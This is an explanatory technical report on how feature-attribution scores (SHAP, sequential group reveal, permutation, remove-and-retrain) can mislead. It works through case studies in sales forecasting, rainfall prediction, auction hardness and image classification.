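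Keeping the two retraining scores separate preserves the difference between a group's value alone and its value alongside the others, and Au and colleagues advise always reading the scores together. In their simulation, $G_1$ reduced the error by 3.93 alone but gave no improvement when the other groups were present, which is the pattern of a group with a substitute. The scores do not identify the substitute, so the auditor has to hold out groups jointly to find it. Testing pairs may not be enough, because with three copies of a signal, holding out any two still does not increase the error.

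## A grocery sales forecaster whose promotion signal appeared to be ignored

A trained forecaster has no short formula that an auditor can check by hand, so the auditor needs further tests to explain a near-zero score. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) describes such a score in a neural network that forecasts grocery sales.

The data come from the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita and were used in a forecasting competition. Kechyn, Yu and colleagues (2018) describe their second-place model in *Sales forecasting using WaveNet within the framework of the Kaggle competition*. It was a WaveNet, a network whose stacked filters cover longer and longer stretches of the past. They gave it past sales, along with promotion flags for past and future days. They dropped oil prices, holidays and store transactions because these did not correlate with sales. Choosing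 inputs this way is risky because a group that is useless alone can be essential in combination with others, as in the product model. Kechyn now counts holidays among the causes of the largest short-term swings in sales.

The 2026 network covers 174,685 series, each the daily sales of one item in one store. It forecasts the next 16 days of sales from the last 90 days of sales and promotion flags. This time the flags cover only past days, because a shop may not know its future promotions when it makes the forecast.

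Kechyn first scores each position (one kind of data on one day) with a gradient-based version of SHAP, then sums the scores within each group. For an item almost always on promotion, the promotion group can get a share of essentially zero, which would suggest that the network ignores promotions. Kechyn considers that conclusion false and replaces the summed scores with a different method.

The replacement starts from a blank input, with every channel at a reference value. It then reveals the true values one group at a time, in a fixed order, and records the forecast after each step. If $m_k$ is the input after the first $k$ groups have their true values back, the score of group $k$ is

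$$c_k = \hat f(m_k) - \hat f(m_{k-1})$$

Suppose the model forecasts 20 units from the blank input. Adding the seasonal pattern raises the forecast to 50, then adding the recent trend raises it to 60, and adding promotions raises it to 75. The scores are 30, 10 and 15, which together with the blank forecast add up to 75.

### Few positions, or scores that cancel

Kechyn says a summed score can collapse because the group has very few positions or because its positive and negative scores cancel. Neither reason is convincing for an item that is nearly always on promotion. If the promotion group is the whole promotion channel, it has 90 positions, as many as the sales channel.

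Cancellation is possible, but it alone doesn't explain why the two methods disagree. If last week's promotion raises the forecast by 5 units and an earlier one lowers it by 5, their scores sum to zero, and revealing both flags together also leaves the forecast unchanged. In a linear model, the summed scores always equal the change from revealing the whole group, provided both methods use the same reference values.

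A gap between the methods therefore needs interactions between inputs, different reference values, or both. Interactions are plausible in a WaveNet. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) score every input at every time step in several other forecasters. They point out that adding up an input's scores across time steps does not give the score it would get as one unit. But different reference values alone can produce the whole gap, even in a model with only one input.

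### A reference value that hides the group

Let the forecast be $\hat f = c + 10p$, where $p$ is 1 on a promotion day and 0 otherwise, and let the item be on promotion on 95 per cent of days. On a promotion day, the SHAP score against the average day is

$$10 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.5$$

Against a baseline of zero, meaning no promotion, it is

$$10 \times (1 - 0) = 10$$

The scores differ by a factor of 20, even though the model, day and scoring formula are the same and nothing cancels or interacts.

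Chen and colleagues note that drawing reference days at random instead of using their average makes no difference in a linear model. In this example, 95 per cent of the reference days also have a promotion and give a score of 0, and the other 5 per cent give 10, so the average is again 0.5. Adding the sales history as an independent input would not help either. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that in a linear model with independent inputs, each SHAP value depends only on that input's own value.

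Gradient-based scores make the problem easy to see. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, write one common version, Gradient SHAP, as

$$\phi_i = E\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

where $b$ is a randomly drawn reference input and the slope is taken at a random point between $b$ and $x$. If the item is on promotion every day in both the input and the references, $x_i - b_i$ is zero at every promotion position. The score is then exactly zero, however steep the slope.

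Both 0.5 and 10 are correct, but they compare the forecast with different baselines. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes SHAP as explaining why the output differs from the average output. If an item is nearly always on promotion, the average already includes most of the promotion's effect, so SHAP gives only 0.5. The planner wants to know what the forecast would be without the promotion, which is 10 lower. The average may also not correspond to any possible day. In the toy model it is $c + 9.5$, but every forecast is either $c$ or $c + 10$.

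The same effect occurs outside retail. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three chaotic equations that meteorologists use as a test case. Near the centre of the system's butterfly-shaped path, small changes in the starting point can send the forecast in a very different direction. But integrated gradients, with the mean state as baseline, gave all three variables little importance there. This is probably because states near the centre are close to the mean, and the method multiplies an average slope by the distance from the baseline.

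It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found mostly small differences between zero and average backgrounds, and the average did better in the few cases where the difference was substantial. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), which scores groups of variables over stretches of time, reports that switching to zeros or random noise lowered a measure of explanation quality by only 4 to 5 per cent on one dataset. These results suggest that the choice of background usually matters little for typical inputs, but they provide little evidence about an input that rarely changes, whose average nearly equals its actual value.

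### What the study can separate

The reference value explains Kechyn's near-zero score only if the SHAP background came from the item's own history or from similar items. Kechyn says the background was a random sample but doesn't say which series it came from. If it came from the whole panel, and 10 per cent of the panel's days had a promotion, the linear model would give a promotion day a score of 9, and the network would not appear to ignore promotions. Interactions would then be the more likely explanation for the near-zero score.

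The paper also doesn't state the reference value for the blank input. If it were the item's own average, the new method would also give 0.5. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background distribution as part of the quantity that SHAP estimates, so scores computed with different backgrounds estimate different quantities.

Switching from summed SHAP scores to the sequential reveal changed the unit being scored, the treatment of order, and possibly the reference value. Kechyn describes the miss in words but does not report both methods' scores for any affected item. The paper is evidence that Kechyn saw summed scores collapse, but it cannot show that summing caused the collapse.

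A small experiment could show why the promotion score was near zero. The analyst would recompute the summed SHAP scores for an item that is nearly always on promotion, using "no promotion" as the reference. If the promotion score jumps, the old reference caused the low score. If it stays near zero, but switching the whole group from that same reference to its actual values changes the forecast a lot, interactions are responsible.

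Even "no promotion" is not quite neutral in these data. The original records leave out days when an item sold nothing. Kechyn fills those days with zero sales and sets missing promotion flags to 0, so a 0 can mean either "not on promotion" or "no record". *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the scores. Reporting the baseline together with the scores, as *OperatorSHAP* (2026) advises, would have settled much of the uncertainty here.

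### Accuracy with and without promotions

Kechyn also trained a network without the promotion channel, which measures how necessary that channel is. The error was 0.6137 without promotions and 0.6102 with them, so including them reduced the error by about 0.6 per cent. This error is the competition's metric, the square root of a weighted average of the squared differences between log(forecast sales + 1) and log(actual sales + 1). Perishable items have a weight of 1.25 and all others a weight of 1.

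Both networks trained for 60 epochs (passes through the training data) with identical settings, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But the paper gives only one result per network, so we can't tell how much of the 0.0035 difference could come from the randomness of training. The 0.6102 is also the best value over the 60 epochs, measured on the same 16 days that Kechyn used to choose the epoch.

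The low necessity would not be surprising even if promotions strongly affect sales, because the network receives only past flags and past sales already reflect the effect of past promotions. A past flag mostly helps interpret the sales history, for example by showing that last week's peak came with a discount and may not last. A planner cannot use this comparison to predict how next week's campaign will change sales, because neither network receives next week's promotions.

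The average over the panel may also hide large gains for some items. The squared error fell from 0.3766 to 0.3723, or about 1 per cent. If the entire gain came from one series in twenty, and those series had equal weights and average errors to begin with, their squared error would have fallen by about 23 per cent. A retailer that dropped the promotion data because of the panel average would then lose that accuracy on the items where promotions matter. The paper doesn't break down the gain by series, so this is only a possibility.

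### What the deletion and insertion curves tested

Kechyn supports the explanations mainly with deletion and insertion tests on 30 series drawn at random from the whole panel. The curves plot how far the forecast is from its original value, so a good ranking should make the deletion curve rise and the insertion curve fall faster than a random order would.

The mean gap between the ranked and random curves was 0.217 for deletion ($p < 0.001$) and 0.271 for insertion ($p < 0.01$). Over five random draws of the SHAP background, the deletion gap ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 and the insertion gap from 0.269 to 0.284. Results varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 for deletion and 0.44 for insertion, so a good average does not reliably indicate a good result for any particular item.

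These results appear to test the older SHAP scores, not the new group scores that Kechyn presents them as validating. The procedure ranks single positions, whereas the sequential reveal gives one score per group and does not rank the positions within it. The repeated runs vary the SHAP background, which the sequential reveal does not use. The curves therefore show that SHAP, the method that missed promotions, ranks positions better than a random ordering does, but they provide no evidence about the group decomposition.

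A ranking can also do well on these curves while missing the most important position. Suppose that masking any of the 90 sales positions moves the forecast by 1 unit, masking yesterday's promotion flag moves it by 10, and masking the other 89 flags does nothing. If a ranking puts all the sales positions first and yesterday's flag last, the first half of the deletions moves the forecast by 90 of the possible 100 units, compared with about 50 for a random order. The area between the two curves is about 0.175 of the maximum, compared with 0.275 for the correct ranking. The faulty ranking still easily beats a random order, which is the only comparison Kechyn makes.

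The masking value can weaken the deletion test further. If the test replaces a flag with the item's own average, the flag changes from 1 to 0.95 and the linear model's forecast falls by 0.5. The deletion curve then agrees with the low SHAP score because both use the same reference. To test the group scores directly, an analyst could mask whole groups, using "no promotion" as the masking value, and include items that are nearly always on promotion.

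### A median that hides a minority

Kechyn then measured how much the network relies on promotions in different series by dividing the average absolute SHAP score on promotion days by the average on other days. A ratio of 1 means the two averages are equal. Across 40 series, the median ratio was 1.02, the mean was 2.70, and about 20 per cent of series had a ratio above 2.

An auditor who saw only the median would probably report that promotions don't matter. But eight of the 40 series, or 20 per cent, had ratios above 2. The 40 ratios add up to 108, so if the other 32 averaged 1, those eight would average 9.5. The median would be the same if they averaged 100, because it depends only on the middle of the distribution. The eight do raise the mean, but many slightly raised ratios could raise it just as much as a few very high ones. Kechyn deals with this properly by publishing the whole distribution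 and describing reliance as heterogeneous. With only 40 series, the true share above 2 could plausibly be from 10 to 35 per cent.

Kechyn included only series with promotions on 15 to 85 per cent of input days, because the ratio is unstable or undefined outside that range. The restriction is sensible for a ratio, but it excludes the items that are almost always on promotion, where the original miss occurred.

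The ratio may also be a poor measure of reliance. In the linear model, let $q$ be the share of days on promotion and use the item's own average as the reference. If the ratio is computed from the promotion scores, it is

$$\frac{|10(1-q)|}{|10(0-q)|} = \frac{1-q}{q}$$

The effect of 10 cancels out, so an item with promotions on half of all days has a ratio of 1 whether a promotion adds 10 units or 1,000. The ratio is above 2 whenever the item is on promotion on less than a third of days, even if the effect is tiny. This may not explain the published figures, because Kechyn's network is not linear and the paper doesn't specify whether the ratio includes the sales channel's scores. But a median near 1 is still weak evidence that most series don't depend on promotions. Removing the flags from the frozen model, one series at a time, would measure reliance without this problem.

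### The order of the reveal

The sequential reveal can also miss a group. For example, a model might forecast sales as $\hat f = s(1 + 0.5p)$, where $s$ is a base level from the sales history and a promotion ($p = 1$) raises the forecast by 50 per cent. The item being explained has $s = 100$ and $p = 1$, and the blank input has $s = 0$ and $p = 0$.

If the analyst reveals the sales history first, the forecast goes from 0 to 100 and then to 150, so promotions score 50. If promotions come first, the forecast stays at 0, because a 50 per cent increase on 0 is still 0, and then rises to 150 when the sales history is added. Promotions score 0 and the sales history scores 150. The extra 50 units appear only when both groups are present, and a single order assigns them all to whichever group comes last. Promotions come last in the example groups that Kechyn lists.

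Kechyn acknowledges that the scores depend on order and baseline, but uses one fixed order to get an exact decomposition based on measured forecasts. Accepting the dependence on order seems unnecessary, because averaging over both orders also uses only measured forecasts and gives promotions 25 and the sales history 125, which still add up to 150. Three groups require only eight combinations, compared with four for a single order. The original SHAP paper, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), also averages over orders so that the scores don't depend on which one is chosen.

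When there are too many groups to run every combination, the analyst can reveal the groups in one order and then in reverse. Zhao and colleagues explain that averaging a group's contributions from the two orders gives its exact Shapley value if inputs interact only in pairs, since each member of a pair comes last once. This condition holds for any linear forecaster scored by squared error. In their tests on one, a single order and its reverse matched the reference values to numerical precision. The benefit varied across non-linear networks and was small for one.

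### Averaging over orders in bank forecasts

Banks have a similar problem when a forecast of loan losses changes from one year's stress test to the next. The two runs may differ in their loan portfolio, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and manual adjustments. According to Mei and Lin, who work at JPMorgan Chase and write in a personal capacity, analysts often use a "walk". They start from last year's run, switch the inputs to this year's version one block at a time, and assign each change in the forecast to the block just switched. This is Kechyn's procedure with last year's run in place of the blank input.

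An earlier paper, *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026), uses a sales forecast to illustrate how the order of corrections affects attribution. A model predicts a price of \$2 and a volume of 16, but the actual values are \$1 and 10, so predicted sales are \$22 too high. Correcting the price first assigns \$16 of the gap to price and \$6 to volume. Correcting the volume first assigns \$10 to price and \$12 to volume, which reverses the ranking. Averaging over both orders assigns \$13 to price and \$9 to volume.

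They also describe a method that takes logarithms, which turns the product into a sum, and then rescales the result to match the gap in dollars. Here it gives about \$13.1 and \$8.9. Kechyn's network also trains on a logarithmic scale. If the network adds a fixed promotion effect on that scale, the order doesn't affect the scores there, but it does when they are measured in units sold.

Mei and Lin recommend scoring whole blocks of inputs by the exact average over all orders when there are few blocks. Five blocks require 30 mixed runs plus the two full ones. For more detail, they split each block's score among its members by averaging only over orders that keep the block together. The members' scores then add up exactly to the block's Shapley value, whereas ordinary SHAP scores may not. The result depends on how the analyst draws the blocks, so they advise fixing these before looking at any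 scores. The paper contains no numerical results, so it doesn't show how much the order matters in a real stress test.

Its most useful requirement for other fields is that the model must be able to run on every mixed input, and the input must make economic sense. A new model may need data that last year's portfolio file lacks, or managers may have approved an adjustment for only one scenario. Mei and Lin would merge such inputs into one block or arrange them in a justified hierarchy. However, a large block can hide important interactions among its members.

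Some of the mixed inputs in the grocery example would probably fail this requirement. If the blank input has zero sales and the analyst reveals promotions first, the network receives a history in which a product was on promotion for most of 90 days and never sold a unit. Such a history can hardly occur in the training data, because the records leave out days without sales and Kechyn's preparation marks those days as not on promotion. The network therefore has to extrapolate, and averaging over orders would include the resulting forecast in the promotion score. A safer comparison keeps the real sales history and changes only the promotion flags, since the data contain many days with sales and no promotion.

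## Retraining without one group when the groups overlap

Retraining avoids impossible inputs of this kind, but it can miss groups that overlap, as it did with the two copies. Real groups rarely duplicate each other exactly, so we need to know how much a partial overlap lowers a hold-out score and whether a frozen model would rank the groups the same way.

### Four weather variables that each cost little

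Anirudh, Sandeep and Kodamana (2026), in *Tracing the Unlabeled Storm*, trained a neural network to forecast seven days of rainfall in the South Asian monsoon region, using map patches that move with large storm systems. The network first learns, without any rainfall data, how five daily atmospheric fields develop: humidity, east–west wind, north–south wind, geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure surface) and outgoing longwave radiation (the heat that the Earth emits to space, which drops where tall storm clouds block it). This part of the network then stays fixed while a decoder learns to forecast rainfall from its output and the last five days of rain.

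Anirudh and colleagues retrained the whole pipeline without humidity, then without each wind component, then without geopotential, to find out what each field adds. The table gives three scores. The continuous ranked probability score measures the error of a whole range of forecasts, so lower is better. Higher is better for the other two. Brier skill compares the model with the local climate average at predicting whether rain will reach 1 mm, and neighbourhood skill gives credit for placing rain of 10 mm or more near where it fell.

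| Fields in the first stage | Ranked probability score (mm/day) | Brier skill | Neighbourhood skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5.78 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Without humidity | 5.80 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| Without east–west wind | 5.81 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| Without north–south wind | 5.88 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Without geopotential | 5.81 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Removing any one field raised the error by only 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, so each field looks nearly dispensable by that measure. North–south wind looks less dispensable on the skill scores. Removing it raised the error by 1.8 per cent but lowered the Brier skill by 12.8 per cent and the neighbourhood skill by 6.1 per cent. The increase in error looks small because much of the total error is probably unavoidable. Brier skill counts only the improvement over the climate average, so the same loss is a larger share of it.

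Anirudh and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these runs, and the smallest differences may be due to chance. When they retrained a different part of the model, the branch that makes single forecasts, from three random seeds, its neighbourhood skill varied by 0.01 to 0.02. Removing humidity or east–west wind changed neighbourhood skill by at most 0.02, while removing north–south wind lowered it by 0.04.

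They never held out the fifth field, outgoing radiation. Their tracking procedure uses it to find the storms, and they argue that removing it would change which patches exist, so the runs would no longer share a test set. This leaves a large gap in the evidence, because radiation is also the only field in the network's close-up view of each storm. The other four appear only in a wider view of the surroundings.

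Anirudh and colleagues conclude that the network spreads its information redundantly over all five fields. The table fits that conclusion, but it would look much the same if radiation supplied nearly all the information and the other four fields contributed little. Retraining without those four fields would distinguish the two explanations while leaving the storm tracks unchanged. If the error stayed near 5.8, radiation would be enough. If it rose sharply, the four fields must have been compensating for one another when only one was held out.

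Radiation itself also seems testable. The tracker could keep choosing the same patches while the network no longer received the radiation field. This would require redesigning the close-up view. The result would probably understate how much the field matters, because the position of each patch would still reveal something about the radiation.

### A 36 per cent gap with several causes

Anirudh and colleagues found a much larger loss than these when they gave the same architecture only rainfall to learn from in the first stage. Its error was 36 per cent higher than the five-field model's, at 7.52 mm per day against 5.54. (The five-field model scores 5.54 here and 5.78 in the table because the two comparisons average the errors differently.) This is their closest approximation to a joint hold-out. On its face, it shows that fields that are hardly necessary individually matter a great deal together.

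But the rain-only model differs from the five-field model in more than its inputs. Because rain is intermittent, the rain-only model had only 226 windows (twelve consecutive days along a storm's track) for the first stage, while the five-field model had 3,885. The test sets also differed, with 118 windows for the rain-only model and 337 for the five-field model.

The choice of test windows could matter a lot. On 169 windows that an operational weather forecast also covered, the same five-field model scored 6.81 instead of 5.54. If the rain-only model's 118 windows were as difficult as those 169, the gap between the rain-only and five-field models would shrink from 36 to about 10 per cent.

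Rainfall alone seems to be a poor basis for the forecast. A conventional network trained on rainfall history and tested on all 337 windows had an error of 7.38, 33 per cent above the five-field model's. But that network was far smaller and had a different design, so neither comparison isolates what the five fields contribute together.

Another test in the same paper shows why auditors shouldn't assume that a network needs a field just because it has stored information about it. Anirudh and colleagues fitted simple linear models to the network's internal state to recover each field's average over the patch. The models recovered 85 per cent of the variance for geopotential, the most of any field, yet removing geopotential left Brier and neighbourhood skill essentially unchanged. They recovered 68 per cent for north–south wind, the field whose removal did the most damage.

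### Six groups in an auction model

In some auctions, people can bid for bundles of goods, and finding the most valuable set of compatible bids can take a long time. A common-sense shortcut is to accept bids from the most valuable down, but this goes wrong when one big bid blocks several small ones that are worth more together. Kang (2026), in *Learning Structural Hardness for Combinatorial Auctions*, trained a small neural network to predict how far the shortcut will fall short of the best result, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network receives 20 summary features of each auction, divided into six groups.

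For each group, Kang set the columns to zero and retrained the network from scratch with three seeds. This amounts to leaving the group out, because a column that is always zero carries no information. The full model had a mean absolute error of 0.0336. Removing the correlation between bid values and congestion raised the error by 0.0002, and removing any of the other five groups lowered it by 0.0005 to 0.0013. The full model's error ranged from 0.032 to 0.035 across three runs, so all six changes are within the variation between seeds.

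Shuffling single features in the trained network gave very different results. The mean squared error rose by 0.013 for the mean bid value, by 0.009 for the spread of bid values and by 0.008 for the spread of the ratio of a bid's value to the capacity it needs. An increase of 0.013 means that the root-mean-square error after shuffling is at least 0.11. That is large for a model with a mean absolute error of 0.034, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable.

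Those three features belong to just two groups, bid value statistics and conflict structure. These are also the two groups whose removal lowered the retrained error most, by 0.0011 and 0.0013. The reductions are too small to show that the next version would do better without the groups that contain the most influential features, but hold-out retraining clearly does not reveal that the existing network relies on these groups.

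A likely reason is that Kang's groups overlap. An unusually large bid shows up both in the bid values and in the ratio of value to capacity, which Kang placed in the conflict group, so a model can detect such a bid from either group when the other is missing. Kang held out only one group at a time, so testing this explanation would require holding out both together. An analyst could also move the ratio features into the value group before running any test, which would keep most of this signal in one place.

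Bid density, the number of bids competing for each item, may be an even clearer case. Elsewhere in the paper, Kang sorts auctions into hard and easy ones using only a measure of how unevenly the bids are spread over the items. Hard auctions cluster around 0.34 on this measure and easy ones lie above 0.43, so a single cut-off separates them almost perfectly. Yet retraining without the whole bid-density group slightly reduced the error. If the two experiments used similar auctions, this group is nearly enough on its own to tell hard auctions from easy ones, but removing it does no measurable harm, just as with removing one of the two copies.

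Kang's comparison can't show how far apart the frozen and retrained scores are, because the frozen scores cover single features in squared error and the retrained scores cover groups in absolute error. Shuffling each of the six groups as a whole and reporting the same error measure for both tests would have made them comparable. All the auctions are synthetic, and their makers built in one particular kind of trap, which may make the groups overlap more than they would in real auctions.

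### Past rainfall in four Indian cities

A study of rainfall forecasts is a closer match because it applies both tests to the same input group and reports both results in the same units. In *Benchmarking ConvLSTM for One-Day-Ahead IMDAA Rainfall-Field Prediction across Four Indian Cities*, Ghosh, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for Bengaluru, Delhi, Kolkata and Mumbai. Each model predicts the next day's rainfall from seven days of data. The data come from a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a weather model.

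Ghosh and colleagues trained each network with and without past rainfall, using five seeds. They then chose one network per city and design by validation error and shuffled six input groups, one at a time: past rainfall, wind, humidity, cloud cover, surface pressure and evaporation. They did this for two designs that process the days in sequence: FC-LSTM, which treats each day's map as a flat list of numbers, and ConvLSTM, which preserves the map's spatial layout.

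The table shows how much the error in city-average rainfall rises under each test, in millimetres per day. A negative number means the error fell.

| City | Network | Training without past rainfall | Shuffling past rainfall in the trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | FC-LSTM | 0.01 | about 0.32 |
| Bengaluru | ConvLSTM | −0.01 | about 0.32 |
| Delhi | FC-LSTM | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Delhi | ConvLSTM | −0.01 | 0.53 |
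| Kolkata | FC-LSTM | 0.09 | small |
| Kolkata | ConvLSTM | −0.05 | small |
| Mumbai | FC-LSTM | 1.46 | 3.60 |
| Mumbai | ConvLSTM | 1.09 | 5.79 |

In Mumbai, both tests show that past rainfall matters. Shuffling it hurt performance more than shuffling any of the other five groups, and all the networks did worse when trained without it. The two tests' results also roughly match in Kolkata, where both show little effect for these two designs. The results differ in Bengaluru and for Delhi's ConvLSTM, where the trained network relies on past rainfall but a new network trained without it does equally well.

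Even in Mumbai, the two tests rank the designs differently. Training without past rainfall hurt FC-LSTM more, while shuffling it hurt ConvLSTM more. ConvLSTM's error rose by 5.79 with shuffled rainfall but by only 1.09 when trained without rainfall, so a ConvLSTM trained without it must recover much of the lost accuracy from the other inputs. Shuffling also adds to the difference because another day's rainfall can itself cause prediction errors.

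These comparisons are limited, partly because the hold-out figures are averages over five networks and the shuffling figures come from one. Ghosh and colleagues removed only past rainfall before retraining, so the study can't show whether retraining would rank all six groups in the same order as shuffling. They also warn against comparing the raw changes between cities, because Mumbai's rainfall varies far more than Bengaluru's.

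A near-zero hold-out score can result from a model's poor use of a group as well as from overlap, as ConvLSTM's results in Delhi show. The simplest forecast in the study, which repeats the latest day's rainfall, had an error of 14.54 there, lower than that of any trained model. ConvLSTM's error was about 16.1, and training it with past rainfall instead of without it changed the error by only 0.01. Past rainfall could therefore support a better forecast than ConvLSTM produced, even though the group had almost no necessity for that model. An auditor could correctly report that rainfall history was redundant for ConvLSTM in Delhi, but would be wrong to call it redundant in the data.

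For the Kolkata networks, as for the telescope classifiers, whether an input is necessary depends on the model's design. A third network, which uses convolutions without any sequential processing, had an error 0.79 higher when trained without past rainfall. FC-LSTM's error was 0.09 higher and ConvLSTM's was 0.05 lower.

Ghosh and colleagues also grouped the same inputs by day. They replaced all the weather and rainfall data for one day at a time with typical values from the training period. In all eight networks, replacing the latest day raised the error more than shuffling any one kind of data across all seven days. For Kolkata's FC-LSTM, the increases were 1.96 for the latest day and 0.57 for surface pressure, the most important kind of data. Overlap would produce this pattern, because variables measured on the same day can stand in for each other and replacing the day removes them all.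 The sum of several separate effects would also produce it. In either case, putting overlapping inputs in the same group can reveal a dependence that the more obvious grouping divides into small effects.

### Three frozen scores for an air-quality model

The word "ablation" can leave it unclear which test researchers ran. In *Air Quality Downscaling with Station-Guided Pseudo-Supervision*, Wang, Foti and colleagues (2026) trained a network to turn a coarse European forecast of fine-particle pollution into a map with a resolution of about 1 km. The network also receives data on buildings, population, land cover, elevation, wind and satellite measurements of airborne particles. The researchers scored these inputs in one region using permutation, gradients and what they call leave-one-channel-out ablation.

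Wang and colleagues' ablation, like Kang's, sets a channel to zero and measures the change in error. But they run the existing network, while Kang trains a new one. By this report's definitions, their ablation and permutation scores both measure predictive contribution, and nothing in their analysis measures necessity.

The two frozen-model tests agree well. Both rank the coarse pollution forecast and the building data highest. Land cover, wind and elevation have smaller but mostly positive scores. The satellite measurements and the population data have slightly negative scores, so the network did a little better in this region when Wang and colleagues overwrote them.

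The gradient scores are spread more evenly, and most channels have a noticeable share. Wang and colleagues explain that a network can respond strongly to a channel without that channel improving its accuracy. This is the difference between reliance and predictive contribution. An auditor who used only ablation to check whether the satellite data influence the map would get the wrong answer.

The gradients are an imperfect measure of reliance, however. Wang and colleagues take the slope of the squared error, not of the prediction. For a prediction $\hat f$ of a true value $Y$, the slope with respect to an input $x$ is

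$$\frac{\partial (\hat f - Y)^2}{\partial x} = 2(\hat f - Y)\,\frac{\partial \hat f}{\partial x}$$

The first factor is zero wherever the prediction is exact, however strongly the network responds to the input there. The score therefore gives extra weight to places where the network makes large errors. The score also depends on each channel's units unless the channels share a common scale, because a slope per metre of elevation is a thousand times smaller than a slope per kilometre. Wang and colleagues average absolute values and rescale them to add up to 100, so a gradient score cannot be negative, while the other two scores can.

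Ablation and permutation both test the same network in the same region, so their agreement adds less confidence than it might seem to. It is also little help in deciding which data a future version needs. Population and building data overlap heavily, since people live where there are buildings. The network may have learned to use the building data and make little use of the population data. If so, a new network trained without the building data might get much of the same information from population. Only retraining would show whether the building data, which score near the top here, are hard to replace.

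### Frozen scores for parts of a network

The same choice between freezing and retraining arises when the groups are parts of the model. In *TopoSHAP*, Papillon and Miolane (2026) study networks that process structures such as molecules, with their atoms, bonds and rings. Each component passes information along one kind of link, such as between atoms that share a bond or from a bond to the atoms at its ends. Removing a component leaves the input data in place, so the same information may still pass through other components. Overlap is therefore likely here too, although the scores describe the network's design rather than its data.

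Papillon and Miolane's main experiments have eleven components, which can be combined in 2,048 ways. Training a network for every combination would take too much computation, so they train one network with all eleven components for a short time and freeze it. They then switch components off in every combination and measure accuracy on validation data. This gives exact Shapley values, but only for that one network.

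Papillon and Miolane state that these values don't establish which components a separately trained network would need, because a network may learn to rely on just one of two equally useful components. The training was also short, so the balance between components may still change before training is complete.

They also cite earlier work showing that Shapley values are unsound for choosing between players that can do the same job. So they start with all eleven components and remove one at a time, using the frozen network's accuracy rather than Shapley values to choose the next one to remove. They then fully train the shortlisted designs, which provides a check that the frozen scores can't. They report that this method needs up to 11.3 times less computation than the usual search.

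Removing components in sequence helps when they overlap. Suppose the frozen network can get the same information from either of two components. Removing the first barely reduces performance, but the second is then the only source, so removing it would reduce performance a lot and the procedure keeps it. If the analyst instead tested the removal of each component from the full network, both would look expendable.

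### When a near-zero score is the right answer

Holding out one group at a time and retraining can give every group in an overlapping set a score of zero, but each zero is correct for someone who plans to drop only that group and retrain. Someone simplifying Kang's network could leave out all five conflict features and lose no measurable performance, even if that group had a high Shapley value.

The answer covers only one removal, however. Once the conflict features are gone, the bid value statistics may be the only remaining way to detect large bids, and their earlier score no longer applies. Anyone who wants to drop a second group has to run the hold-outs again from the smaller model. This matters for the storm forecaster, whose four small losses add up to 0.18 mm per day, because dropping all four fields together could produce a larger loss.

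It also helps to decide in advance how much loss counts as near zero. The storm model's 0.5 per cent loss for humidity came from runs without intervals, so the true loss could be several times as large. Kang's results are somewhat firmer because they average three seeds, but the sign of most changes is still uncertain.

None of this applies if the model won't be retrained. If Bengaluru's rainfall feed starts delivering records for the wrong days, the forecaster needs to know how much the current model's error will rise. The relevant estimate is the increase of about 0.32 mm per day that Ghosh and colleagues found by shuffling, not the 0.01 from training a new FC-LSTM without past rainfall.

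## Remove-and-retrain tests of image classifiers

The hold-out tests so far have removed the same columns from every case. The first retraining tests for images instead blanked out different pixels in each image. Researchers designed them to check attribution maps, which score every pixel of a single image, and the important pixels differ from image to image. Varying the blanked pixels makes the results harder to interpret, because a new network can learn from where the blanks are as well as from the remaining pixels.

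### How ROAR works

Before 2018, the usual check was a deletion test on the frozen network. Its weakness is that a network may fail on a heavily blanked image simply because it has never been trained on anything similar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. (This is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker ran the shuffling experiments with Mentch.)

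The tests used ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled training photographs, and ResNet-50, a standard image network. The network classified 76.68 per cent of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 per cent when a random 90 per cent of the pixels were blanked. New networks trained on photographs blanked in the same way reached 63.53 per cent accuracy. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the unfamiliar inputs, since the remaining 10 per cent of pixels still contained most of the information needed.

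Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has five steps:

1. Train a network on intact images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Rank the pixels in each image by score, and replace the top share with the mean value of each colour channel.
3. Train a new network from random starting weights on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
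4. Repeat the training five times and average the accuracies.
5. Do this for shares of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, and compare the results with those for a random ranking.

If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels and retraining should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ranking methods on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They made 540 altered datasets, including some that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700.

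The table shows the average test accuracy, in per cent, after the top-ranked 90 per cent of pixels were removed. Lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge filter | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
| Gradients | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
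| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
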